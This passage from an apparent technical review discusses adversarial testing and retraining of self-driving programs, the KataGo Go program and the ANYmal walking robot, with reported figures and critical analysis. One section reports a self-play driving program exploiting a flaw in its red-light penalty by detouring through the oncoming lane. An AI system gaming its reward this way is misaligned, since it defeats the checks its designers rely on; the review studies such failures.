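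Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulated and real driving tests. They warn that simulators can agree with each other and still disagree with physical results. They also say that simulated failures may carry over only partially, citing *Mind the Gap!*, in which Stocco and colleagues compared a small physical car with its digital copy. Small cars are cheap to crash, but results from them don't necessarily apply to full-size ones.

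Few of the 235 studies reviewed by Lambertenghi and colleagues show directly whether a car that fails in simulation would also fail on the road. They found that 132 compared simulation with reality in some direct or matched way, but only eight reported pass-or-fail results or how often the automated system disengaged. Researchers more often compared sensor readings, speeds or paths, which can be misleading.

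KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a blog post from a research group that works on self-driving cars, gives an example in which a recorded car travels at 100 kilometers per hour. If a driving program safely slows to 70 in the same lane, its path differs from the recording by an average of 18.75 meters, compared with only 0.90 meters if it keeps its speed and swerves off the road.

### Filtering out crashes that shouldn't count

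A simulated crash may be physically impossible, unavoidable for any driver, or caused by a fault in the simulator. Changing the system to prevent such a crash could do harm. In the tests of the Trondheim ferry, redefining failure removed only some of the unavoidable crashes.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, instead check whether the adversary left enough room. Their adversary drives the only other car on a simulated two-lane highway. A collision doesn't count if the adversary cut in or braked when it was too close, or accelerated into the back of the car under test. When the adversary is ahead in the same lane, the minimum safe gap in meters is

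(v² − u²)/(2b) + v × t + 5

where v is the speed of the car under test, u is the adversary's speed, b is the braking both cars can manage (5 meters per second squared) and t is the reaction time. The first term is the extra distance that the faster car needs to stop. The second is the distance it covers before it starts to brake.

Humeniuk and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, so if both cars are traveling at 25 meters per second (56 miles per hour), the safe gap is only 10 meters. For a driver who took one second to react, it would be 30 meters. This filter may therefore accept as valid a crash that no human could have avoided. Whether such a crash reveals a weakness depends on whether the real car could react in 0.2 seconds.

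The adversary earns 30 points for a valid collision and loses points for an invalid one in proportion to how far it intruded on the safe gap. A second search then varies the starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds, and replays the adversary's successful moves while the car under test responds freely. With the same testing budget, the two searches together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learned adversary alone.

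An older learned adversary, rewarded for any collision, found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that chose all its moves in advance. Humeniuk and colleagues think this was because the adversary's reward did not favor valid failures. This result suggests that a poorly chosen reward can cancel the advantage of learning.

The researchers also grouped about 200 distinct failures of each driving program into roughly 12 patterns. If each pattern has a single cause, engineers have about 12 weaknesses to repair in each program instead of 200.

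The tests used a simple two-dimensional simulator and two driving programs with little training. The filter checks that the adversary kept its distance, but only a physical test can show that the crash would happen. The filter may also discard useful cases, because people do cut in too closely on real roads, and a good driver can sometimes still escape by braking early or changing lanes.

### Learning from real crashes

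Another approach is to make the adversary behave like road users in recorded crashes. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) began with roughly 1,000 surveillance videos of traffic accidents and excluded unavoidable collisions and videos that were too unclear, leaving about 144 crashes. The researchers used vision software to extract the approximate paths of 385 people and vehicles.

The researchers trained a neural network on these paths and a much larger collection of ordinary driving to recognize similar unsafe driving. Their method creates a dangerous scenario by generating 32 possible paths for the adversary, keeping the six that come closest to the car under test, and picking the one that most resembles known unsafe driving. In one example, an earlier method made the adversary drive straight into the car under test, while the new one made it cut in and narrowly miss.

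Stoler and colleagues tested the method by training driving programs on its scenarios. They added it to two earlier methods and measured how often the resulting programs completed a trip.

| Training scenarios | Completed trips | Crashes | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First earlier method | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| With crash records added | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| Second earlier method | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
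| With crash records added | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

The reported average improvement of 9.2% is relative to the earlier success rates, and the absolute gain is three to four percentage points. Crash rates barely changed, and most of the gain came from the driving programs leaving the road less often. All the tests were in simulation, and the programs still failed more than half of their trips, so it is hard to say how much the scenarios would help a car good enough to put on the road.

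*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* presents CrashSim, a method that focuses on the seconds before a crash. Real drivers usually notice the danger and try to brake or swerve, but simulated adversaries often keep accelerating. CrashSim looks up a similar real crash and adapts its timing to the simulated scene. Emergency maneuvers make up 32% of the crash sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's simulated crashes, and 12% when CrashSim runs without the crash records.

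The researchers gave CrashSim statistics on how often different types of crash occur and used it to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near misses. When the crashes were sorted into five broad types, about 9% of them would have had to change type to match the real mix. The figure was 28% without the component that uses the statistics to interpret each scene. As with the Michigan traffic model, some agreement was to be expected, because CrashSim had been given the statistics.

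Five driving programs that performed almost equally well in ordinary simulated traffic performed very differently on this set. The set is therefore useful for comparing programs, but these results don't show that the programs that did better on it would crash less on real roads.

Crash records describe collisions between human drivers, but a driving program may fail in situations that people handle easily. The pedestrian at GoMentum did nothing reckless, and most drivers would have waited. An adversary that searches only for situations resembling past crashes might never generate such a test.

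### Neural simulators

Rules about how other cars behave can't identify crashes caused by the simulator itself. Poor simulated images can cause such crashes, because the driving program may fail to recognize a road or parked car that it would recognize in a photograph. A *neural simulator* reduces this problem by using a neural network or similar model, trained on recordings of real drives, to generate what the car's sensors would detect.

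Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, tested how much a simulator's images affect test results. A program that steers from camera images drove a real Volkswagen along 450 meters of a residential street in Munich at 20 kilometers per hour, with parked cars narrowing the lane. The researchers then reconstructed the street in the CARLA simulator and tested the same program there, first with CARLA's own images and then with images from a model they trained on a recording of the street.

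The real car completed all three runs. In simulation with CARLA's images, the driving program failed all three, leaving the road twice and hitting a car once, each time less than a quarter of the way along the route. With the more realistic images, it completed all three. An engineer who trusted the results from CARLA's images would have tried to repair a fault that didn't appear in any real run.

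Even with the realistic images, the simulated car was still outside the intended driving corridor 67% of the time, by about half a meter on average, while the real car never left it. Because the real car never failed, the experiment could reveal only false alarms, not whether the realistic images would reproduce a real failure.

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone and car maker, tested six versions of its driving software in a neural simulator and in real vehicles. According to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the two tests ranked the versions similarly, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are presumably negative because one test scored good driving and the other counted errors.

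This is relevant to repairs because an engineer who has changed the software mainly wants to know whether the new version is better. But with only six versions, the 95% confidence intervals for the strength of these correlations are about 0.24 to 0.99 and 0.09 to 0.98. A simulator could also rank the versions correctly even if most of its individual crashes were false.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) ran the same driving programs in two neural simulators with the same traffic and physics. This isolates the effect of the generated images, but it compares the simulators with each other, not with physical tests. KE:SAI, NVIDIA and a Hong Kong research group have organized a competition that tests driving programs on thousands of unseen scenes from ten countries in a shared neural simulator. The common test makes it easier to compare programs from different groups, but the simulator may still be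 inaccurate.

Adversarial tests are especially hard to check against reality. Researchers can compare a neural simulator with a recorded drive because they know what the cameras detected. *FlowSim* (2026) points out that no such reference exists for an arbitrary invented scene. An adversary creates such a scene when it moves a car or pedestrian away from its recorded path. Good agreement on recorded drives therefore gives limited assurance that the simulator is accurate in the scenes where adversaries find failures.

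### Failures that simulation misses

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false alarms, which waste engineers' time, from *false confidence*, which results when real failures are missed because the simulator is easier than reality. The GoMentum study had three false alarms and one case of false confidence. That one case deserves more attention than its share of the total suggests, because nearly all simulated tests end safely, so even a low rate of false confidence among them could mean many missed failures.

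If the GoMentum percentages applied to all 1,294 tests, the 2% that were unsafe in simulation would fail on the track 62.5% of the time, and the other 98% would fail 6.7% of the time. More than four-fifths of track failures would then come from tests that the car passed in simulation. The true share is probably lower, because ten of the 15 runs behind the 6.7% figure repeated tests chosen for being close to failure. But even if only 1% of the tests that were safe in simulation failed on the track, they would account for 44% of the failures there.

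Missed failures are much harder to measure than false alarms. Engineers can measure false alarms by repeating a sample of the simulated failures with a real car. To measure missed failures, they have to physically test cases that looked safe in simulation, and almost all of those will go well. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 track runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. At 25 runs a day, eight people would need 12 days to do this for one pedestrian at one intersection. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 120 days.

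Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired simulated and physical tests, with full counts of agreements and both kinds of disagreement. They also want researchers to turn the existing United Nations guidelines for evaluating simulators into measurable criteria. Until then, engineers can reconstruct real crashes in simulation and check whether the simulated car crashes too. This is a cheaper way to find failures the simulator misses because it needs no new physical tests, but it reveals only failures that have already happened on a road.

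## Experiments that retrain systems on the failures found

A program built on a neural network rarely has a faulty line of code to correct, so engineers usually address a simulated failure by training the program further on hard cases from the adversary. They can fairly easily show that the retrained program does better against the same adversary, but it is harder to show that it does better in ordinary traffic or that a new adversary can't defeat it just as quickly.

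### A game for two players

Adversarial training treats the system and the adversary as opponents in a game. Let π be the system's policy, α the adversary's policy, and R(π, α) the total reward that the system collects in one run. The aim is to find

max over π of ( min over α of E[R(π, α)] )

where E means the average over chance events. For any given π, the inner part finds the adversary that hurts it most. The outer part then picks the π whose worst result is the least bad. This is a *minimax* problem.

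The minimax formula contains no disturbance model, so it doesn't account for how often the worst case happens. Suppose one driving policy scores 100 in ordinary traffic and 20 against the worst adversary, while another scores 90 and 60. Minimax training selects the second because its worst score is higher. But the second has the higher average only if the worst case occurs in more than one run in five, far more often than it would on any real road.

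Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a car or a robot. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, approximated the solution by taking turns:

1. Freeze the adversary and train the system against it for a while.
2. Freeze the system and train the adversary, whose reward is the system's reward with the sign reversed.
3. Go back to the first step.

The researchers tested this on a simulated pendulum and several simulated walking and swimming robots, with an adversary that pushed on parts of the body. Robots trained this way coped better with changes to their mass or the friction of the ground. In these simple simulations, the training also improved their performance when nothing was pushing them.

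When a system and its adversary are trained in turns, they can cycle through the same strategies. For example, a car might learn to brake early because the adversary keeps cutting in. The adversary then switches to following closely, so that braking early causes a rear-end crash. The car learns to brake late, and the adversary goes back to cutting in. Each round looks like progress, but the worst case never improves. One way to guard against this is to keep runs from earlier adversaries in the training data.

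### When the adversary wins too easily

An adversary with too much power can ruin the training. Suppose a car scores 1 point for crossing an intersection, loses 10 for crashing, and gets 0 for waiting. If one crossing in 1,000 ends in a crash, crossing scores 0.989 points on average. If the adversary can cause a crash in half of all crossings, the average falls to −4.5, and the car learns to wait forever. Waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of a crash exceeds one in 11. If the adversary can cause a crash every time, whether the car crosses or waits, all policies score −10 and the car can't learn which are better.

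The direct remedy is to limit the adversary by capping the size of each disturbance, letting it control only a few cars, or penalizing it for straying from normal traffic. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the last two limits. Its method starts from a model that generates realistic traffic, selects a few nearby cars, and steers them toward a collision.

In their experiments, when they steered the cars only toward causing trouble, 88% of runs ended in a collision, at an average impact speed of 17 meters per second. When they also steered all the traffic toward paths that were physically possible and within traffic rules, 51% of runs ended in a collision, at about 2 meters per second. The second adversary is probably better for training, since more of its collisions could happen on a real road.

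Researchers have to set limits like these by hand, and a limit that suits a system early in training may be too loose or too tight once the system has improved. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed PAIRED, a method that adjusts the difficulty automatically. It adds a second learner, which attempts the same scenes as the system in training. The adversary's reward is the *regret*, the second learner's score minus that of the system in training.

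Here are three invented scenes, with 1 point for arriving safely and 0 for failing:

| Scene | Car in training | Second car | Minimax adversary's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian steps out well ahead | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck falls from a bridge onto the car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax adversary earns the same reward for the pedestrian and the truck, and the truck may be easier to arrange. An adversary trained on regret earns a reward only for the pedestrian, because the second car has shown that a better response exists. Once the first car learns that response, the regret falls to zero and the adversary has to find another scenario. In the PAIRED maze experiments, a minimax adversary tended to build unsolvable mazes.

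Regret exposes a failure only when the second learner does better than the first. If both cars hit a pedestrian whom a human driver would have avoided, the regret is zero and the adversary earns no reward for building that scene again. Differential stress testing of ACAS X had the same limitation, because it could find only the encounters that TCAS handled better. Still, the idea has spread to driving. *Pictura* (Yin, 2026) describes versions in which a teacher proposes scenarios that are hard but solvable, and credits them with improving performance in rare situations.

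### Retrained cars in ordinary traffic

In 2023, Zhang, Peng and colleagues introduced closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), an early driving experiment. They took recorded traffic scenes and used a motion-prediction model to propose plausible paths for one of the other cars. They then chose a path that the other car was likely to take and that was likely to hit the car driven by the program in training. They based this choice on the program's recent driving, so the chosen paths changed as it improved. The program drove better in scenes it had not trained on, with both the adversarial traffic and the original recorded traffic.

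More recent work uses stronger adversaries. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a program to turn left across oncoming traffic. Their adversary falsifies the program's observations rather than steering other cars. It can alter values such as the distance and speed of the six nearest vehicles by up to a fixed amount.

Fan and colleagues also depart from the minimax formula by rewarding their adversary only for collisions. The driving program earns up to 1 point per step for speed and loses 1 point for a collision, so an adversary with the opposite reward could gain as much by keeping the car still for one step as from the collision penalty. With the collision-only reward, the adversary learns to plan several small distortions that together cause a collision.

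Two constraints on the program are meant to protect ordinary driving. With accurate observations, it must choose actions that the adversary's network rates as unlikely to lead to a collision. With falsified observations, it must act much as it would have with accurate ones.

The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. The attack columns show the largest change the adversary could make to any observation, on the program's own scale.

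| Training method | No attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (SAC) | 0% | 0.6% | 64.6% | 93.5% |
| With safety constraints (FNI) | 0% | 9.6% | 49.8% | 93.0% |
| Earlier adversarial training (DARRL) | 1.5% | 2.5% | 42.8% | 31.8% |
| New adversarial training (IGCARL) | 0% | 4.0% | 25.5% | 12.8% |

Each row shows a separately trained program, so the table compares training with and without an adversary, not one program before and after a repair. Under the strongest attack, training with an adversary improves the result greatly, from 93.5% to 12.8%.

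The "no attack" column, the one relevant to normal use, shows no gain, and it could not have shown one because the standard program already had no collisions. Each rate comes from 200 runs, and by the 3/n rule, 200 runs without a collision only put the rate below 1.5%. A program that crashed on one left turn in 100 would be dangerous, yet it would have a 13% chance of completing 200 turns without a crash. The adversarial training did no visible harm. The new program drove about 4% slower than the standard one, so it had not learned to wait indefinitely.

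Under the weakest attack, the adversarially trained program crashed more often than the standard one (4.0% against 0.6%), though results varied enough between runs that the difference may be due to chance. Adversarial training helped only when the falsified readings were large and deliberately chosen, and ordinary sensor errors are not deliberate.

Another oddity in the last row is that the adversary allowed a change of 0.05 caused half as many collisions as the one limited to 0.03. It can do everything the more limited adversary can, so it should cause at least as many. If the same program faced both attacks, the stronger adversary must have failed to find some effective attacks, and 12.8% understates the collision rate that changes of up to 0.05 can cause. If Fan and colleagues trained a separate program for each limit, the two figures are compatible. In either case, a collision rate under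 attack depends on how effective the adversary is as well as how well the program drives.

Guo and colleagues used their generated traffic to retrain a program that plans its route along a map of lanes. On the scenes they used for tuning, collisions fell by 100% under the weaker attack and 43% under the stronger one. On separate test scenes they fell by 30% to 37.5%, so checking the repair only on the tuning scenes would have overstated its benefit. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid had likewise kept falling from new starting positions.

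A reduction of a third on new scenes is still real progress, because the program must have learned something more general than how to survive particular encounters. But in the main tests of the original program, just over half of the runs under the stronger attack ended in a collision. If the new scenes were about as hard, roughly a third of the runs would still end in a collision after retraining.

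Guo and colleagues give no collision rate for ordinary traffic, and the program's ordinary driving appears to have changed. Average acceleration, which they use as a rough measure of evasive effort, rose by 27% on the tuning scenes under the weaker attack. On the test scenes they report that it fell by 98% and 131%, and they conclude that the program became more conservative in unfamiliar places. An average can fall by more than 100% only if it changes sign, which here would mean more braking than accelerating. Some of the reduction in collisions may therefore have come from slowing down, which has its own drawbacks on a busy road.

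Stoler and colleagues retrained programs on scenarios modeled on real crashes and also found a gain that was mostly unrelated to crashes. So the driving experiments consistently show that retraining helps against the kind of adversary used in the training. They provide very little evidence on whether it improves a car that was already good in ordinary traffic.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by retraining on trouble that arises in use. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, give a driving program a model that predicts what will happen over the next few steps. They combine the predicted chance of a safety violation with the model's uncertainty into one number they call fear. When fear passes a threshold, a human or a backup program takes over, and the driving program later learns by imitating what that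 human or backup program did. The threshold is lower in surroundings that the model predicts badly, so the takeover happens sooner there.

Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations with about the same task performance. Like operational testing, this method has the advantage of collecting training cases roughly in proportion to how often the program meets them, but very rare dangers take a long time to appear. A danger also will not trigger a takeover if the model confidently fails to predict it.

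### Learning from traffic with no adversary

Some of the programs that drive best in simulation were trained without an adversary rewarded for causing crashes. They learned through *self-play*, in which every simulated road user runs the same program and learns at the same time. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum, because the other cars improve as the program does.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program through self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. The program covered 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. They used no human driving data or hand-written scenarios to train it.

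The traffic was still difficult because each simulated road user had its own randomly chosen priorities. Some drove cautiously, some were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the flow. No driver could see the others' priorities, so each had to be ready for all of them. The researchers also discarded up to 80% of the training data, keeping the moments when an action was clearly better or worse than expected. Like dense reinforcement learning, this concentrates training on the few most useful moments.

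So the program encountered many careless drivers but no hostile ones. A driver that places little weight on avoiding collisions will sometimes cause one, but it gains nothing from it. Such drivers are arguably more like those on real roads than an adversary is.

The program beat the best specialized programs on three standard benchmarks. On one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes based on recorded traffic. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that the program could have avoided five. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the program's car or the scene began with a collision already under way.

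In a separate test, the program traveled more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash. But the comparison is heavily biased in the program's favor, because every other road user was a copy of it, set to put safety first.

The benchmark results suggest how much that helped. Each Waymax scene covers less than 100 meters, so all 44,097 cover less than 4,410 kilometers. The five avoidable collisions therefore amount to at least one every 882 kilometers, over 3,000 times the rate in the test among copies. This isn't a road crash rate either, because the scenes include many merges, difficult turns and encounters with pedestrians, and some of the simulated drivers behave strangely. The program's safety record depends on the other drivers, just as the Michigan crash estimates depended on the traffic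 model.

Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues have since released an open-source version (*Announcing OpenGigaflow*) that matches the original on the benchmarks and needs one graphics processor instead of eight.

A less successful attempt is more informative about failures. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained programs on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one in a real car. On a standard set of CARLA routes, their better-known design, a Transformer, scored 29 out of 100, while the original Gigaflow program scored 93. The Transformer collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, and most of its lost points came from other mistakes, especially at red lights.

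The researchers watched 110 red-light violations. About 84% probably occurred because the two simulators used different rules for when a car has entered the intersection. In the other 16%, the program exploited a flaw in the penalty. The simulator penalized cars for crossing a line that spanned only their own lane, so the program drove around it through the oncoming lane.

The program also got stuck when it pulled out to pass a car and met another coming the other way. Both cars braked, and then neither made room. In self-play, the other driver is a copy of the program that has learned to resolve such encounters, but CARLA's traffic has no such training. *SPACeR* (2025) notes more generally that programs trained through self-play can drift from human habits and then fail to coordinate safely with people. Training partly on human driving can keep them closer to those habits.

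Sisask and colleagues found these problems by watching recordings, because self-play has no step that searches for the finished program's failures. A learned adversary might exploit a flaw like the red-light loophole. None of the three benchmarks on which Gigaflow excelled involves training an adversary against the program being tested, so a high score doesn't show how the program would perform against one. Researchers have trained adversaries against a program that learned the board game Go by self-play.

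### Attacking KataGo again

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any human. In 2023, Wang and colleagues showed that a learned adversary could beat it in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of its own, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring. Human players can easily learn to defend against this attack.

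In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several repairs by attacking the repaired programs again. They could submit any position to a repaired program and see its response, but they couldn't see its weights.

KataGo's developer made the first repair. From December 2022, the developer started a small share of the program's self-play games from positions that contained the ring, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary, so the repair passed the usual check of replaying the known failure.

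Tseng and colleagues then continued training the old adversary against the repaired program. Its win rate went from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defense had used. It won with a slight variation on the original ring.

They also trained an adversary starting from a much earlier version that had not yet learned the ring trick. It found a different weakness, inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games with 6% as much training as KataGo had received. Continuing only from the version that had already learned the ring trick could easily have missed this weakness.

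In February 2024 the developer added positions from the newer attacks to KataGo's training. Another new adversary, which built a larger ring, beat the retrained program.

How well an attack works depends on how far KataGo searches before each move, which the researchers measure in *visits*. About 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
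|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| New program with a different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the experiment in the last row, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods and so might fail to track a large ring. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would correct a shared mistake.

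### Nine rounds of attack and defense

For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues used full adversarial training. They trained the program against the adversary, then the adversary against the improved program, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the program's training games were against the latest adversary. The rest were self-play, which preserved the program's ordinary strength.

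In each of the nine rounds, the program soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, and it could still beat the earlier ones. Judged only by these results, all nine repairs succeeded.

But the adversary from the ninth round beat the final program in 90% of games, using 26% as much computing as the program had used in total. It still won 42% when the program searched 65,536 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games against the program at 512 visits per move, using less than 5% as much computing as the program. After about 500 days of processor time, it was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, a rate the original adversary had taken longer to reach against the unrepaired KataGo.

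All these adversaries used some version of the ring, varying its size, its position and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but the program learned to handle only the versions it saw, not the ring in general.

The training did make the program harder to beat when it searched deeply. At 4,096 visits, the fresh adversary won 4% of games, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the unrepaired KataGo. More training did not help the fresh adversary, and a second fresh adversary also stopped improving.

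That 4% is not a reliable measure of the program's safety, because the ninth-round adversary won 42% of games even when the program searched much more deeply. The weakness was still there, but the fresh adversary hadn't found a way to use it. Similarly, the programs in rounds five, six and eight looked robust because the adversaries trained against them did poorly, but the ninth-round adversary later beat all of those programs.

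Defending against any one known attack took little computing. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the program. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a program might become fully robust if it could train on a large enough variety of attacks, and that the obstacle is the computing needed to produce them. They also suggest training against a whole population of different opponents, or letting the program keep learning while an attacker probes it.

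### How far Go carries over

Tseng and colleagues regard Go as an easy case because the program is already far better than any human, the adversary can only place stones on a board, and the program can be made harder to exploit without getting worse at ordinary play. A self-driving car has none of these advantages. They argue that if repairs fail in Go, repairs will probably be even harder in more open-ended settings.

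A good reply to this is that a Go adversary may make any legal move to win, while most drivers are only trying to reach their destination. KataGo had the ring weakness for years while playing at a superhuman level, because ordinary opponents almost never built the ring. In the terms of Frankl and colleagues, the fault had a very high detection rate under attack and a tiny failure rate in use. Repairing it completely would have made almost no difference to KataGo's results against ordinary opponents.

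For the same reason, a repair can fail a re-attack test even if it greatly improves reliability in ordinary use. Suppose a driving program has a weakness with 100 variants, and five of them cause 90% of the resulting crashes in ordinary traffic. Retraining on those five removes 90% of these crashes, but a fresh adversary can use any of the other 95 to cause failures as often as before. Retraining on the 95 rare variants instead would make failures much harder for the adversary to find, but would reduce crashes in ordinary traffic by only 10%.

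So KataGo's losses are weak evidence that adversarial training would fail to reduce crashes on the road, but better evidence about how repairs generalize. Koopman's heavy tail of surprises becomes manageable if one repair fixes a whole family of them, and the ring is a very clear example of such a family. People grasp it after a few examples, while KataGo needed separate training for each version. Guo and colleagues' result is more encouraging, since about a third of the collisions on new scenes disappeared. But neither result suggests that a program will usually learn the general lesson from a few cases.

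The Go results also apply directly where someone wants the system to fail. Human experts can carry out several of the KataGo attacks without a computer. A person who learned of a similar weakness in a driverless car could exploit it in every car in the fleet, however rarely it arose in ordinary traffic. The minimax formula suits security against such people much better than it suits reliability in normal use.

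A re-attack test of a car would therefore need limits that the Go tests did not. The new adversary should face the same disturbance model as the old one, so that it can't win just by behaving more wildly. Engineers should train some adversaries starting from the old one and others from scratch, since in Go the two kinds found different weaknesses. They should also report how much compute each adversary used, because stopping an adversary's search early makes any repair look good. Finally, they should weight the failures by their probability in ordinary traffic, as Feng and colleagues did with their crashes.

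## Trials of adversarially trained robots on real hardware

The cars in those retraining experiments drove only in simulation, and Go programs don't operate in the physical world. Robots that walk or pick things up are easier to test physically, because a failure usually means a fall or a dropped object. Engineers can run controllers trained with and without an adversary on the same physical task and compare their performance.

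In the most complete example, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, 2024) trained an adversary to make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, fall in simulation. They then tried the attack on the physical robot, retrained the controller, and attacked it again.

### An adversary with realistic limits

ANYmal's controller takes in sensor readings and a command for how fast to walk and turn, and decides 50 times a second how to move the joints. The adversary worked at the same rate and could interfere in three ways:

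- It could change the command, by up to 0.5 meters per second in each direction and about 29 degrees per second of turning.
- It could falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees.
- It could push on the feet with up to 15 newtons along each axis, roughly the weight of 1.5 kilograms.

None of these could change by more than a tenth of its maximum per time step, so a disturbance took at least a fifth of a second to build from zero to full strength. The 3-degree limit matches motion-capture measurements of the robot walking on a flat indoor floor, where the error in its orientation estimate peaked at almost 3 degrees. Shi and colleagues did not disturb the joint sensor readings because those sensors' errors are negligible.

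Even within such limits, an adversary trained in the ordinary way tends to flip between extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do. The researchers therefore penalized it for abrupt changes. They measured how much each layer of the adversary's neural network can amplify a change in its input, then multiplied these measures together. The product is an upper limit on how sharply the adversary's output can respond to a small change in what the robot is doing, so keeping it low makes the attacks smooth.

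The adversary lost a point for every time step the robot stayed up, and earned smaller rewards for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its joints. When the researchers instead gave the adversary the controller's reward with the sign reversed, as in the minimax formula, it made the robot walk badly but never fall. Most of the controller's reward was for walking accurately, so a long stretch of bad walking reduced that reward more than a fall did.

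### Push tests and human attackers

Shi and colleagues first attacked a simple controller that walks without sensing the terrain. In simulation, they told it to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 meters per second while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. For comparison, they ran four standard tests with the same maximum force: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes in random directions, and a 0.2-second jolt.

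None of the standard tests, which used random pushes, caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary caused one every time with a well-timed series of equally weak pushes. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 trials without a fall put the chance of falling in a standard test below 0.3%. That estimate is sound for random pushes but doesn't cover well-timed ones.

Engineers often look for weaknesses by hand, so the researchers also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the same simulated robot. Each had five minutes to push it and change its sideways and turning commands with a joystick. Only three made it fall. In their successful attacks, the robot lasted 4.0 to 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds against the adversary. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers hid the joint readings from the adversary and limited it to five actions a second. But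 the adversary had already been trained, and the volunteers might have done much better with a few days to experiment.

### The attack on the physical robot

The second controller was much stronger. The team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American robotics competition, had used it to walk robots through tunnels and caves, and Shi and colleagues say it rarely fails in the real world. For the physical test, the adversary altered only the commands and the orientation estimate, because the researchers could not reproduce its precisely timed pushes on a real robot.

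With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the attack toppled the simulated robot and destabilized the real one, which the researchers stopped before it could damage itself. The attack failed on both robots when errors were limited to 2 degrees. Simulation and reality agreed at both settings, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many times they ran the attack on the real robot, so its success rate there is unknown. The GoMentum study, by contrast, reported five unsafe runs out of eight.

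The 2-degree result is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the researchers scaled down the errors from an attack designed for 3 degrees. An adversary trained with a 2-degree limit might have found a different sequence of errors that worked.

They conclude that the risk of meeting such a failure in operation is "non-negligible", since real orientation errors come close to 3 degrees. The evidence doesn't establish this, because in their simulations no single kind of interference could topple the robot within the limits. The adversary needed at least two together, so an orientation error would have to coincide, moment by moment, with the wrong commands or pushes. Each disturbance is realistic by itself, but the study has no disturbance model to estimate how often they would combine this way. The fault may resemble KataGo's ring, which an attacker could exploit at will but ordinary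 opponents almost never built.

In simulation, a similar adversary also toppled a robot whose controller plans its steps from equations of motion, so the weakness isn't unique to neural networks.

### Repairing the controller

To repair the controller, Shi and colleagues trained a new adversary that could use all three kinds of interference, then trained the controller further in simulation. The controller had a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. Such random variation, called *domain randomization*, is the usual way to prepare a controller for differences between the simulator and the real world. Engineers vary factors such as friction, the robot's mass and sensor noise so that real conditions fall within the range used in training. The researchers kept the adversary's share low because a robot that keeps falling can become overcautious, like the car that learned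 to wait forever at the intersection.

They then trained new adversaries against the repaired controller, with limits on the orientation error ranging from 0.1 to 5 degrees. All the adversaries failed, both in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator also disturbed the robot. This is a stronger test than replaying the old attack, and the widest limit was well above the 3 degrees that had been enough for an attack to succeed before the repair.

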